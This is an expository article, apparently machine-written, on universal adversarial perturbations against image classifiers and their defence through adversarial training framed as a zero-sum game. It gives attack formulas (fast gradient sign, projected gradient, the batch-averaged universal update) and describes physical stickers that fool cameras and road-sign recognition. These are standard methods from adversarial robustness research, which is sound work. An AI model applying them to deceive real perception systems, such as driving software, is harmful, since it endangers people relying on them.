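# Training Classifiers Against Universal Perturbations as a Zero-Sum Game Solved by Fictitious Play

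## Universal perturbations, adversarial training and zero-sum games

A universal perturbation is a single small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer on almost any image it is added to. Defending classifiers against such changes is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems whose inputs come from someone who wants them to fail. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) treated the defence as a game between two players with opposed interests, one choosing the classifier and the other the perturbation. They trained the classifier with a version of fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player responds to all of the other's past moves.

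### How a classifier learns, and how the same calculation helps an attacker

An image classifier is a function that maps pixel values to one of a fixed set of labels. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Training requires example images x with their correct labels y, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) that measures how badly the classifier does on one example. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

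Training uses stochastic gradient descent to lower the average loss over the examples. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ gives, for each parameter, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. At each step, the training program computes this gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction. It repeats this step many thousands of times.

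An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. It then shows how to change each pixel so that the loss goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. ε is the attacker's budget, the largest change allowed in any pixel. From here on, it is given on the usual intensity scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of about 64 made a simple classifier mislabel 99.9% of the altered images and a stronger network mislabel 89.4%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. Photographs need far smaller changes, and in one example the attack changed a network's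 prediction by moving each pixel one step on the scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small perturbations can cause misclassification because the networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. If every pixel value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this increase grows with n, which is about 150,000 for a colour photograph of ordinary size for these networks.

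The formula contains x, so the attacker has to redo the calculation for each image. The result is a per-input perturbation.

### One perturbation for nearly all images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues asked whether a single perturbation v could change a classifier's label for nearly all natural images. They required that the size of v stay below a bound and that the classifier's label for x + v differ from its label for x on at least a chosen share of images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes.

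They built each perturbation from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then tried it on 50,000 other images that had played no part in the calculation. With a budget of 10 they obtained these fooling rates on six well-known networks:

| Source network of the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
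| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

The last column matters for an attacker who does not know which network is in use: a perturbation made for one network still changed between two fifths and three quarters of the labels on another. Very little data was necessary either. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. (A fooling rate is not quite an error rate. It counts changed labels, including those of images that the network had already got wrong, so one cannot simply subtract it from 100% to get universal accuracy, the share of perturbed images that the classifier labels correctly.)

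The result was a surprise, because there is no obvious reason why one perturbation should change the labels of thousands of unrelated images. On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the universal perturbation changed about 85% of labels, while random perturbations of the same length changed about 10%. They traced the difference to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier switches from one label to another. For many images they computed the shortest step across the boundary, and they found that these steps lie mostly within a small set of shared directions. A vector picked at random from the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of labels on new images. The shared directions therefore explain a good part of the effect, and the rest comes from choosing the perturbation carefully within them.

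A network can also have many universal perturbations. The researchers found five nearly perpendicular ones for GoogLeNet by shuffling the same training images into different orders. This seems to make defense harder, since a network that has learned to resist one may not resist another.

As a defence, they computed a pool of ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and continued its training for five more passes through the data, adding a perturbation from the pool to each training image with probability one half and adjusting its strength to the image. They then attacked the new network with a freshly computed perturbation. The fooling rate had fallen from 93.7% to 76.2%, though the network made slightly more errors on clean images. When they repeated the procedure with a new pool computed for the improved network, the fooling rate was 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

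As they describe the procedure, each round used perturbations made for the latest network. The numbers do not establish whether the network forgot the earlier ones. It may have kept its resistance to the first pool while the attacker still had plenty of other directions left, or five passes may have been too few.

### Why an attacker might prefer a reusable perturbation

An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image can do at least as much damage to any given classifier as one restricted to a single universal perturbation. They could always choose that same perturbation for every image.

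A per-input attack requires a separate optimisation for each image. A universal attack needs hardly any computation when it is carried out, as the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) notes, because the attacker only adds a stored pattern. The attacker also doesn't need to see the input beforehand, which makes attacks on physical equipment possible. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed a few faint dots on a transparent sticker and put it over a camera lens, where it altered every frame in the same way. To a person the dots look like slight blurs. In tests with five pairs of object and target label, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label about half the time (the paper gives both 49.6% and 52%), and its accuracy fell to 27%. Each sticker was universal only within one class of object, such as keyboards,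 for which it was designed to work from many angles and distances.

Other attacks put the pattern on the objects themselves. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes plain stickers that go in the same position on every street sign, so no sign needs its own design. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that someone who fixes a patch to roadside infrastructure may not know what software the passing cars run. The attacker would then depend on the kind of transfer between networks shown in the table above.

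All six networks in that table are convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters. Results are more mixed for vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) reports that universal perturbations can undermine them too, but *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) reports that perturbations designed for convolutional networks have shown limits against them.

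Another reason Pérolat and colleagues singled out universal attacks was that the attacker has fewer options than in the per-input case, so they thought an efficient defence might be possible.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence against per-input perturbations is to train on them. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in passing that the procedure could be interpreted as learning to play an adversarial game.

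Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form that most later work uses. They started from robust optimisation, the practice of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, and wrote the goal of training as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over examples (x, y), and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds, for each image, the δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. If the resulting value is small, no perturbation in S can do much harm, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

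Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which applies the fast gradient sign method in several small steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. Each round of training computes a perturbation for every image in a batch against the current parameters, adds the perturbations to the images, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered batch. The next round computes new perturbations from scratch.

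It is not obvious that this works. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case perturbation is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact solution of the inner problem, and neither holds here. The evidence is experimental. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Running the attack on single images from 100,000 different starting points also gave similar final losses, which suggests, but does not prove, that gradient methods could not have found a much stronger perturbation.

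Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. These figures from 2017 are a useful baseline, but they have long been surpassed. They also found that networks trained only against the one-step attack, at large perturbation budgets, became good at handling that attack but had no robustness to the multi-step one, which shows that a classifier can adapt too closely to the particular attack it trains against.

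### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Game theory has a vocabulary for this kind of contest. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so a single number describes each outcome. One player wants it high and the other wants it low. When both have finitely many options, a table holds the entire game. In rock-paper-scissors, with the row player wanting a high number, the table is:

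| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a single option, such as "rock" in rock-paper-scissors. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the options, such as one third each. A best response does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent, as paper does against rock. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone.

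Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If each player keeps responding to the other's latest move with the option that beats it, play cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where both players choose at random and play each option a third of the time. Every option then earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

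The order of play matters in pure strategies as well. A row player who has to announce a pure strategy first will lose 1, and one who hears the column player's choice first will win 1. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing removes this difference in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write A for the table, and p and q for the mixed strategies of the row and column players, so that the average outcome is pᵀAq. The minimax theorem states that

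max over p of min over q of pᵀAq = min over q of max over p of pᵀAq

The common number is the value of the game, which is zero for rock-paper-scissors. In the plain terms of Shah, in *Game Theory*, it does not matter which player commits first. (A player who commits to a mixed strategy reveals the probabilities and keeps the actual draw secret.)

The left side cannot exceed the right, because moving second and knowing the opponent's strategy never hurts. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) derives the reverse inequality from Nash's later theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Let v be the average outcome at such an equilibrium. The row player cannot gain by deviating, so the column player's strategy holds every row to at most v, and the right side is therefore at most v. By the same reasoning, the row player's strategy guarantees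 at least v, so the left side is at least v. The two sides must then be equal. The argument also shows that the equilibrium strategies in these games are exactly the strategies with the best worst case.

That property is attractive in a defence because it holds even against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy and responds to it perfectly. Shah notes, however, that another strategy may do better against an opponent who plays badly. The theorem as stated also assumes a finite table, which the possible networks and perturbations do not form in any practical sense.

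Pérolat and colleagues proposed to look for such an equilibrium between a classifier that minimizes the loss and an attacker that maximizes it using the same perturbation on every image. They see standard adversarial training as a rough way of solving this game, in which the classifier trains on only the most recent perturbations. They had the classifier train on the earlier ones too. Experiments have to test whether this makes it more robust than training on only the latest.

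## Robust training written as a two-player game

To treat the contest between classifier and attacker as a game in the strict sense, one has to fix what each player may choose and what number results from each pair of choices. Pérolat and colleagues do this for a training set D of N images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The classifier picks a function f from a set F, for instance all the functions that one network architecture can compute with different parameter values. The attacker picks a perturbation ξ. Adding ξ to every image turns D into an altered training set D_ξ, and the outcome of the game is the average loss of f on that set:

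L(f, D_ξ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + ξ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one image, usually cross-entropy. The classifier minimises this average, and the attacker maximises it within the budget ‖ξ‖∞ ≤ ε. The same definition covers universal patches, except that the attacker pastes ξ over part of each image, at a random position, angle and size, instead of adding it.

Cross-entropy, used here as the game's outcome, is only a proxy for what a defender mostly cares about, the share of wrong answers. That share changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot lower it directly. The proxy is reasonable for the classifier. A network that mislabels an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least log 2, about 0.69, and a small average loss therefore means few errors.

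The link is weaker for the attacker. Suppose one perturbation causes one image in ten to be misclassified with a loss of 10 and leaves the other nine near zero, while another causes all ten to be misclassified with a loss of 0.9 each. The attacker prefers the first because its average loss is higher, although it causes a tenth as many errors. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, described this tendency in universal attacks, where the attacker must trade off the loss on many images when choosing one perturbation. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, showed that substituting the loss for the error count removes all guarantees about the trained classifier's robustness. They proposed giving the two players different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

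### Who moves first

Robust optimisation, applied to this game, means solving

min over f in F of max over ξ of L(f, D_ξ)

The order of the min and max determines who moves first. For each f, the formula takes the perturbation that is worst for that f. The attacker therefore chooses after seeing the classifier, and the classifier is chosen in anticipation of that attack. This is called a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. If the order is swapped to max over ξ of min over f, the attacker commits first and the classifier is retrained in response. In a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's choice before choosing.

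In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) argue that the classifier should be the leader because its parameters are often public knowledge. The reverse order is less realistic, since a defender seldom knows the attack in advance, but its value is a lower bound on the worst-case loss of any defence.

They also found that anticipating the attacker's reaction can matter in training. On MNIST, they trained a classifier against a second neural network that computed a perturbation for each digit. One method accounted for the attacker's response when updating the classifier, and another alternated ordinary gradient steps between the two networks. At perturbation budgets of about 13 and 25, both methods kept the error rate below 2% against a freshly trained attack network. At a budget of about 51, the error rate was 36% with the first method and 90% with the second. Neither method solves its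 problem exactly, so some of this difference may come from how well each one optimises.

Pérolat and colleagues describe their game as simultaneous and contrast it with robust optimisation, yet the goal they write down for the classifier is the same min-max expression. The two formulations come apart only when the players may mix. If P is a probability distribution over F, the classifier's problem becomes

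min over P of max over ξ of E[L(f, D_ξ)], with f drawn from P

When a mixed equilibrium exists, the classifier's equilibrium distribution is also its best choice if the adversary sees that distribution before responding, so one can read the game as robust optimisation over distributions of classifiers. The solution also includes a distribution over perturbations that keeps the expected loss at or above its equilibrium value whatever the classifier does, which robust optimisation over single classifiers does not provide.

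Game formulations of learning under attack predate the work on deep networks. Dalvi and colleagues analysed naive Bayes classifiers as players in a game in 2004, Globerson and Roweis studied an opponent who deletes input features in 2006, and Brückner and Scheffer modelled adversarial prediction as a Stackelberg game in 2011. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) modelled the attacker and defender as moving simultaneously. Both have a reason to be unpredictable in this model, and the defender's equilibrium mixed strategy minimises the largest loss the attacker can impose.

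### Two classifiers against two perturbations

A small example shows how much mixing can change. Suppose the classifier can choose only f₁ or f₂ and the attacker only ξ₁ or ξ₂, with these losses:

| | ξ₁ | ξ₂ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **f₂** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the classifier commits to one option first, f₂ is the better choice and guarantees a loss of at most 0.5. If the attacker commits to one perturbation first, the classifier responds to ξ₁ with f₁ or to ξ₂ with f₂, and the loss is only 0.1 either way. The loss therefore depends on who commits first, and no pair of pure strategies is stable. Starting from f₂ and ξ₁, the classifier does better by switching to f₁, the attacker then does better by switching to ξ₂, the classifier by switching back to f₂, and the attacker by switching back to ξ₁.

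Hamm and Mehra saw something similar in real networks, using per-input perturbations on MNIST with a budget of about 25. The fast gradient sign method made an ordinary network mislabel 93.3% of the digits. Retraining the network on a mixture of clean and altered digits reduced its error on those altered digits to 1.1%, but a new attack on the retrained network caused an error of 81.6%. A second round of retraining reduced the error on the new attack to 1.0%, but the error on digits from the first attack rose to 90.4%.

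In this case, the network had lost its resistance to the earlier attack, a possibility that the retraining experiments with universal perturbations on VGG-F had left open. Eighty rounds helped a good deal at this budget. At a budget of about 51, the network after eighty rounds misclassified only 3.1% of digits under a new attack, but still misclassified 68.8% of the digits from the first attack.

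Fictitious play is meant to prevent such cycling, but for a table this small one can find the equilibrium directly. Let the classifier play f₁ with probability p. Its average loss is then

- against ξ₁: 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.4p
- against ξ₂: 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

The attacker will choose whichever is larger. The first expression falls as p grows and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at p = 0.4, where both are 0.34.

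The same calculation works for the attacker. If it plays ξ₁ with probability q, the loss is 0.7 − 0.6q when the classifier uses f₁ and 0.1 + 0.4q when it uses f₂. These are equal at q = 0.6, where the loss is again 0.34. When the classifier plays f₁ with probability 0.4 and the attacker plays ξ₁ with probability 0.6, neither can improve by changing its strategy alone, so the value of the game is 0.34. Mixing lowers the loss the classifier can guarantee from 0.5 to 0.34 and raises the loss the attacker can guarantee from 0.1 to 0.34.

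### The attacker must not see the draw

The classifier's improvement depends on keeping the draw secret. The attacker may know that the defender uses f₁ with probability 0.4, because the calculation already lets it respond to that number. If it also knew which classifier the defender had drawn this time, it would answer f₁ with ξ₂ and f₂ with ξ₁, and the average loss would be

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58

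This is worse than the 0.5 the defender would get by always using f₂. Randomising hurts the defender here when the attacker can see which classifier was drawn, because the attacker can exploit the weaker one whenever it is used.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, include the condition in their definition of a randomised classifier, requiring the draw to be independent of the input so that no attacker can tamper with it. How a defender would meet the condition depends on the product. A company that draws one network and ships it in every camera has in effect revealed the draw, since an attacker can buy a camera and examine it. A system that draws again for every image is better protected, particularly against a universal perturbation, because a sticker on a lens stays the same while the classifier changes with each frame.

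Hiding a fixed classifier is much more fragile than disclosing a distribution over classifiers and hiding only which one is drawn. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) compares the two approaches in a neighbouring problem, in which people change their own features to get a favourable decision. Openly committing to a distribution never increased the learner's risk there, since the distribution can put all its weight on one classifier. In the experiments, mixtures of two decision trees also kept their advantage when people pooled what they had observed, while methods that conceal a fixed classifier did not.

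### When an equilibrium exists

The two-by-two game has an equilibrium because every finite zero-sum game has one. The game between real networks and real images is, strictly speaking, also finite, so it has an equilibrium too. A computer stores every network parameter with finite precision, and pixel values are whole numbers, so a budget of 10 allows 21 possible changes to each of the roughly 150,000 values in a colour photograph. The number of possible perturbations then has about 200,000 digits, which is so large that knowing an optimal mix exists does not help anyone find it.

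Treating pixels and parameters as continuous quantities is more useful. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if the payoff is continuous and each player's set of options is compact. When each option is a list of finitely many numbers, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary. The perturbations with ‖ξ‖∞ ≤ ε form such a set. Pérolat and colleagues write the constraint as ‖ξ‖∞ < ε, which excludes the boundary. If the loss keeps rising up to the edge of the budget, the attacker can then always do slightly better and has no best choice. Replacing < with ≤ fixes this. Network parameters are also unbounded, so their size must be limited too. Cross-entropy varies continuously with pixels and parameters in ordinary networks, so a mixed equilibrium exists once these two changes are made.

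A game whose payoff is not continuous may have no value, even when the players can use mixed strategies. In 1957, Sion and Wolfe constructed a game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1 and the payoff jumps along two lines. With mixed strategies, the maximizing player can guarantee no more than 1/3, and the minimizing player cannot hold the payoff below 3/7. A game that counts errors instead of summing cross-entropy also has jumps, so it might have no value either.

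For per-input attacks, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that both orders of play give the same value when the classifier can draw from a distribution over networks and the attacker can move each input at random within the budget. The proof requires conditions that the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, satisfies for networks with continuous outputs. Under these conditions, there are pairs of strategies arbitrarily close to equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if the classifier chooses from finitely many networks, or if the parameter set is compact and the loss meets a further continuity condition.

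Sion's minimax theorem (1958) guarantees a pure equilibrium when both players' sets of options are convex and compact and the loss is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. A convex loss is one whose value halfway between two options is never above the average of their losses, and for a concave loss it is never below. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* that games between neural networks do not meet these conditions.

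For example, swapping two hidden units of a trained network together with their connections does not change the function, so the old and new parameters have the same low loss. Halfway between the two sets of parameters, however, the two units are identical, so the network has in effect lost one, and its loss will usually be higher. The same problem arises for the attacker, since two perturbations may each do a lot of harm while the one halfway between them does little.

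When one player commits first, a solution exists under much weaker assumptions than those used to guarantee a Nash equilibrium. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) observes that standard adversarial training is a sequential game of this kind, and that a best first move always exists for a continuous payoff on compact sets, even without convexity, although finding it is NP-hard in general. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows something similar for robust training against an attacker who shifts the whole data distribution. A leader-follower solution exists when the parameter set is compact, while the proof of a Nash equilibrium also needs the loss to be convex in the parameters.

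In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that the per-input game has no pure equilibrium when the attacker incurs a small penalty for each input it alters. Such an attacker moves only the inputs that it can push across the decision boundary. This removes one class from a strip on its side of the boundary, so the classifier's best response is to relabel the strip, and then the attack is no longer the best one. Without the penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary and the classifier gains nothing by moving the boundary.

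### When one network can replace a mixture

The non-convexity that Gidel and colleagues describe concerns parameters. If one looks at the functions that the networks compute, the picture improves. Take f₁ and f₂ from the example, and let a new classifier average the probabilities that they give to each label, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. The negative logarithm is a convex function, so on every image

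−log(0.4·p₁ + 0.6·p₂) ≤ 0.4·(−log p₁) + 0.6·(−log p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that f₁ and f₂ give to the correct label. The averaged classifier therefore has a cross-entropy loss of at most 0.34 against ξ₁ and against ξ₂. It does so without any random draw, so the defender has nothing to hide. The two-by-two game excluded it only because F contained nothing but f₁ and f₂. A network of about twice the size can run both and average their outputs.

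Gidel and colleagues base their main theorem on the idea that larger networks can imitate averages of smaller ones. This makes the set of functions that networks can compute almost convex, so for certain games a single pair of large enough networks comes close to an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that both players choose networks and that the payoff is linear in what each network represents. The universal perturbation game meets these conditions only in part, because the attacker chooses a list of pixel changes rather than a network, and the loss is not concave in that list.

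The averaging argument also depends on cross-entropy and fails for error rates. If one classifier is barely right on an image and the other is confidently wrong, their average is wrong. This can happen on every image, even when f₁ is right on half of them and f₂ is right on the other half. Meunier and colleagues note that earlier work proved no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack, so a defender who cares about errors may still benefit from randomness. Researchers disagree about whether randomised classifiers provide that benefit in practice.

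### Equilibria when the perturbation is universal

Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, showed that a single fixed perturbation cannot be the attacker's equilibrium strategy, except in a trivial case.

They assume that F allows an input bias, meaning that if f is in F, so is the function that adds a fixed image b to its input and then applies f. A classifier that knows ξ can then choose b = −ξ and undo the attack. The smallest loss the classifier can reach is therefore the same number m for every ξ, including ξ = 0, so an attacker who commits first to one perturbation gains nothing.

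Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the attacker always plays ξ* and the classifier plays some mix P. The classifier is best-responding, so its loss against ξ* is m. The attacker is also best-responding, so no perturbation causes a loss above m against P. But no classifier can get below m against any perturbation, so no perturbation causes a loss below m either. Every perturbation in the budget, including zero, therefore causes a loss of exactly m against P.

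Choi and Farnia state in their theorem that no equilibrium has a non-zero fixed perturbation. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that such an equilibrium can exist only if the classifier can be perfectly robust to universal perturbations without increasing its clean loss. Otherwise, the attacker has to play a mixed strategy.

The assumption holds exactly for a network whose first layer is fully connected. Such a layer computes Wx + c, and replacing c with c + Wb has the same effect as adding b to the input. In a convolutional layer, each filter usually adds the same constant at every position in the image, so the layer cannot exactly cancel a perturbation with a spatial pattern unless it has a separate bias for each pixel. The theorem is therefore probably best treated as an approximation for ordinary image networks.

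One reason to train on many perturbations is that a classifier trained against a single known perturbation can learn to subtract it, which does not help against others. The classifier cannot do this when the attacker draws the perturbation at random from a varied set.

### Universal adversarial directions

Choi and Farnia then changed the attacker's options so that subtracting the perturbation no longer works. A universal adversarial direction is a pattern δ of fixed length shared by all images. The attacker chooses a separate strength τᵢ between −ε and ε for each image and adds τᵢδ to it. Some images may get the pattern, some its negative, and some nothing. A classifier that subtracts a fixed multiple of δ would damage the images the attacker left unchanged.

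The best direction also differs from the best universal perturbation. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of image i. For small changes, adding τᵢδ raises the loss by about τᵢ(δ·gᵢ). If every image must have the same strength, the total increase depends on the average gradient, and gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. If the attacker can choose each image's strength subject to a quadratic penalty of (λ/2)τᵢ², its net gain on image i is about (δ·gᵢ)²/(2λ). These gains can't cancel because they are squares, so the best δ is the direction that maximizes the sum of (δ·gᵢ)² over the images, which is the first principal component of the gradients.

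Choi and Farnia proved that this approximate version of the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker always uses the same direction, if two conditions hold. First, a certain set of matrices, built from the losses and gradients of all the classifiers in F, must be convex and compact. Second, the gradients must have a single strongest direction at the classifier's best choices. They found a single strongest direction in every trained network they examined, but these were not the robust classifiers that the theorem is about. Convexity is the less plausible condition for neural networks, and they did not test it.

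A classifier that knows δ can also discard the component of each image along δ before classifying, so that the attack has no effect whatever the strengths. The classifier then loses any information in that component. The loss might be small because each image has about 150,000 dimensions, but Mummadi and colleagues cite evidence from Jetley and colleagues that the directions in which a network is vulnerable to universal perturbations are also important for its correct predictions.

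In experiments on ImageNet, Choi and Farnia compared directions with universal perturbations found by an ordinary gradient method, limiting both to a tenth of the average length of an image. Across six networks, the directions changed 90% to 97% of labels, compared with 56% to 80% for the ordinary perturbations. When Choi and Farnia added the same multiple of δ to every image instead of choosing a strength for each, the directions still changed 87% to 94%. Used this way, a direction is a universal perturbation in the usual sense, so most of the advantage seems to come from a better way of finding the pattern rather than from the freedom to vary its strength, which the equilibrium theorem relies on.

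Directions also transferred better between networks. Over the thirty pairs of different source and target networks, they changed 63% of labels on average, compared with 42% for the ordinary perturbations. Choi and Farnia take this as support for their game-theoretic explanation of why universal perturbations transfer poorly. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the theorem concerns a classifier that adapts to the attack, and the target networks in these tests had not adapted.

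### How the risks are ordered

An attacker who can tune the strength for each image is stronger than a universal attacker and weaker than one who can choose any perturbation for each image. Mummadi and colleagues compare the two ends of this range with the case of no attack. For a fixed classifier f, with E for the average over examples (x, y), they define:

- expected risk: E[ℓ(f(x), y)]
- universal risk: max over ξ of E[ℓ(f(x + ξ), y)]
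- adversarial risk: E[max over ξ of ℓ(f(x + ξ), y)]

The expected, universal and adversarial risks use the same loss, and the last two use the same budget. The expected risk is at most the universal risk, because the attacker can choose ξ = 0. The universal risk is at most the adversarial risk, because a per-input attacker can use the same ξ for every input.

An example from Meunier and colleagues shows how far apart the three can be. The inputs are single numbers. Half of them are at 0 and have the label −1, a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and both of these groups have the label +1. The classifier g₁ answers +1 for inputs below −1/2 and −1 for the rest. Its mirror image, g₂, answers +1 for inputs above 1/2. The attacker may move an input by at most 1. Meunier and colleagues give the error rates without an attack and under per-input attack, and the universal column follows from moving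 all inputs by the same amount:

| | No attack | Universal | Per-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| **g₁ or g₂ alone** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Equal random mixture** | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/4 |

A per-input attacker can make g₁ misclassify every input by moving the inputs at 0 to the left and those at −1 to the right. A universal attacker has to move every input the same way, so its best option is to move them all to the left, which leaves the inputs at −1 correctly classified. Choosing the classifier at random helps against both attackers, as long as they cannot see which classifier was drawn.

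Because of this ordering, any upper bound on a classifier's adversarial risk also bounds its universal risk at the same budget. This is a good argument for using ordinary adversarial training to defend against universal perturbations, but the bound doesn't apply to a universal attacker with a larger budget. The argument also assumes that training finds perturbations close to the worst ones. A weak attack underestimates the adversarial risk, and the estimate may then be too low to bound the universal risk.

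Many versions of adversarial training minimise a blend of clean and adversarial loss, and this blend need not be an upper bound on the universal risk either. For g₁, the equal-weight average of the clean risk and the risk under per-input attack is 5/8, below its universal risk of 3/4.

Adversarial risk is an upper bound on universal risk, but the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk need not have the lowest universal risk, and it may give up clean accuracy to resist attacks that a universal attacker could never carry out. Mummadi and colleagues found that standard adversarial training provided strong robustness against universal perturbations but considerably reduced performance on unaltered images. Calculating the universal risk at every training step would require too much computation, because finding a perturbation that works on unseen images requires many images. They therefore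 trained on perturbations shared by small groups of images, which give a tighter upper bound on universal risk with about the same amount of computation as per-input perturbations.

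## How the attacker computes a best response

The attacker holds the classifier fixed and looks for the single perturbation within the budget that maximizes the average loss. If it faces a mixture of classifiers, it averages the loss over the mixture too. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) calls a routine that solves this problem a best-response oracle. A single perturbation is always enough, because a mixture of perturbations never causes a higher average loss than the most harmful one in it. Nobody has an exact oracle for neural networks, so attackers raise the loss in many small steps.

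### One step of the attack

Pérolat and colleagues repeat four operations:

1. Draw a random batch B of training images.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the shared perturbation ξ, and keep only its sign at every pixel value.
3. Average the signs over the batch, multiply by a step size α, and add the result to ξ.
4. Project ξ back to the budget by setting every value above ε to ε and every value below −ε to −ε.

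In one formula, with Π for the projection:

ξₖ₊₁ = Π( ξₖ + (α/|B|) · Σ_{i in B} sign(∇_ξ ℓ(f(xᵢ + ξₖ), yᵢ)) )

The update uses the fast gradient sign method on each image, and only the averaging of the signs across images is new. If raising a pixel's value increases the loss on 70 images out of 100 and lowers it on the other 30, the average sign is 0.4, so ξ increases by 0.4α at that pixel. If the images split evenly, ξ doesn't change at that pixel.

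Pérolat and colleagues used batches of 100 images and ran 20,000 steps for each perturbation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), and 10,000 on ImageNet. A single best response therefore required two million image gradients on either CIFAR dataset and one million on ImageNet.

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, average the gradients first and take the sign afterwards:

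ξₖ₊₁ = Π( ξₖ + α · sign( (1/|B|) · Σ_{i in B} ∇_ξ ℓ(f(xᵢ + ξₖ), yᵢ) ) )

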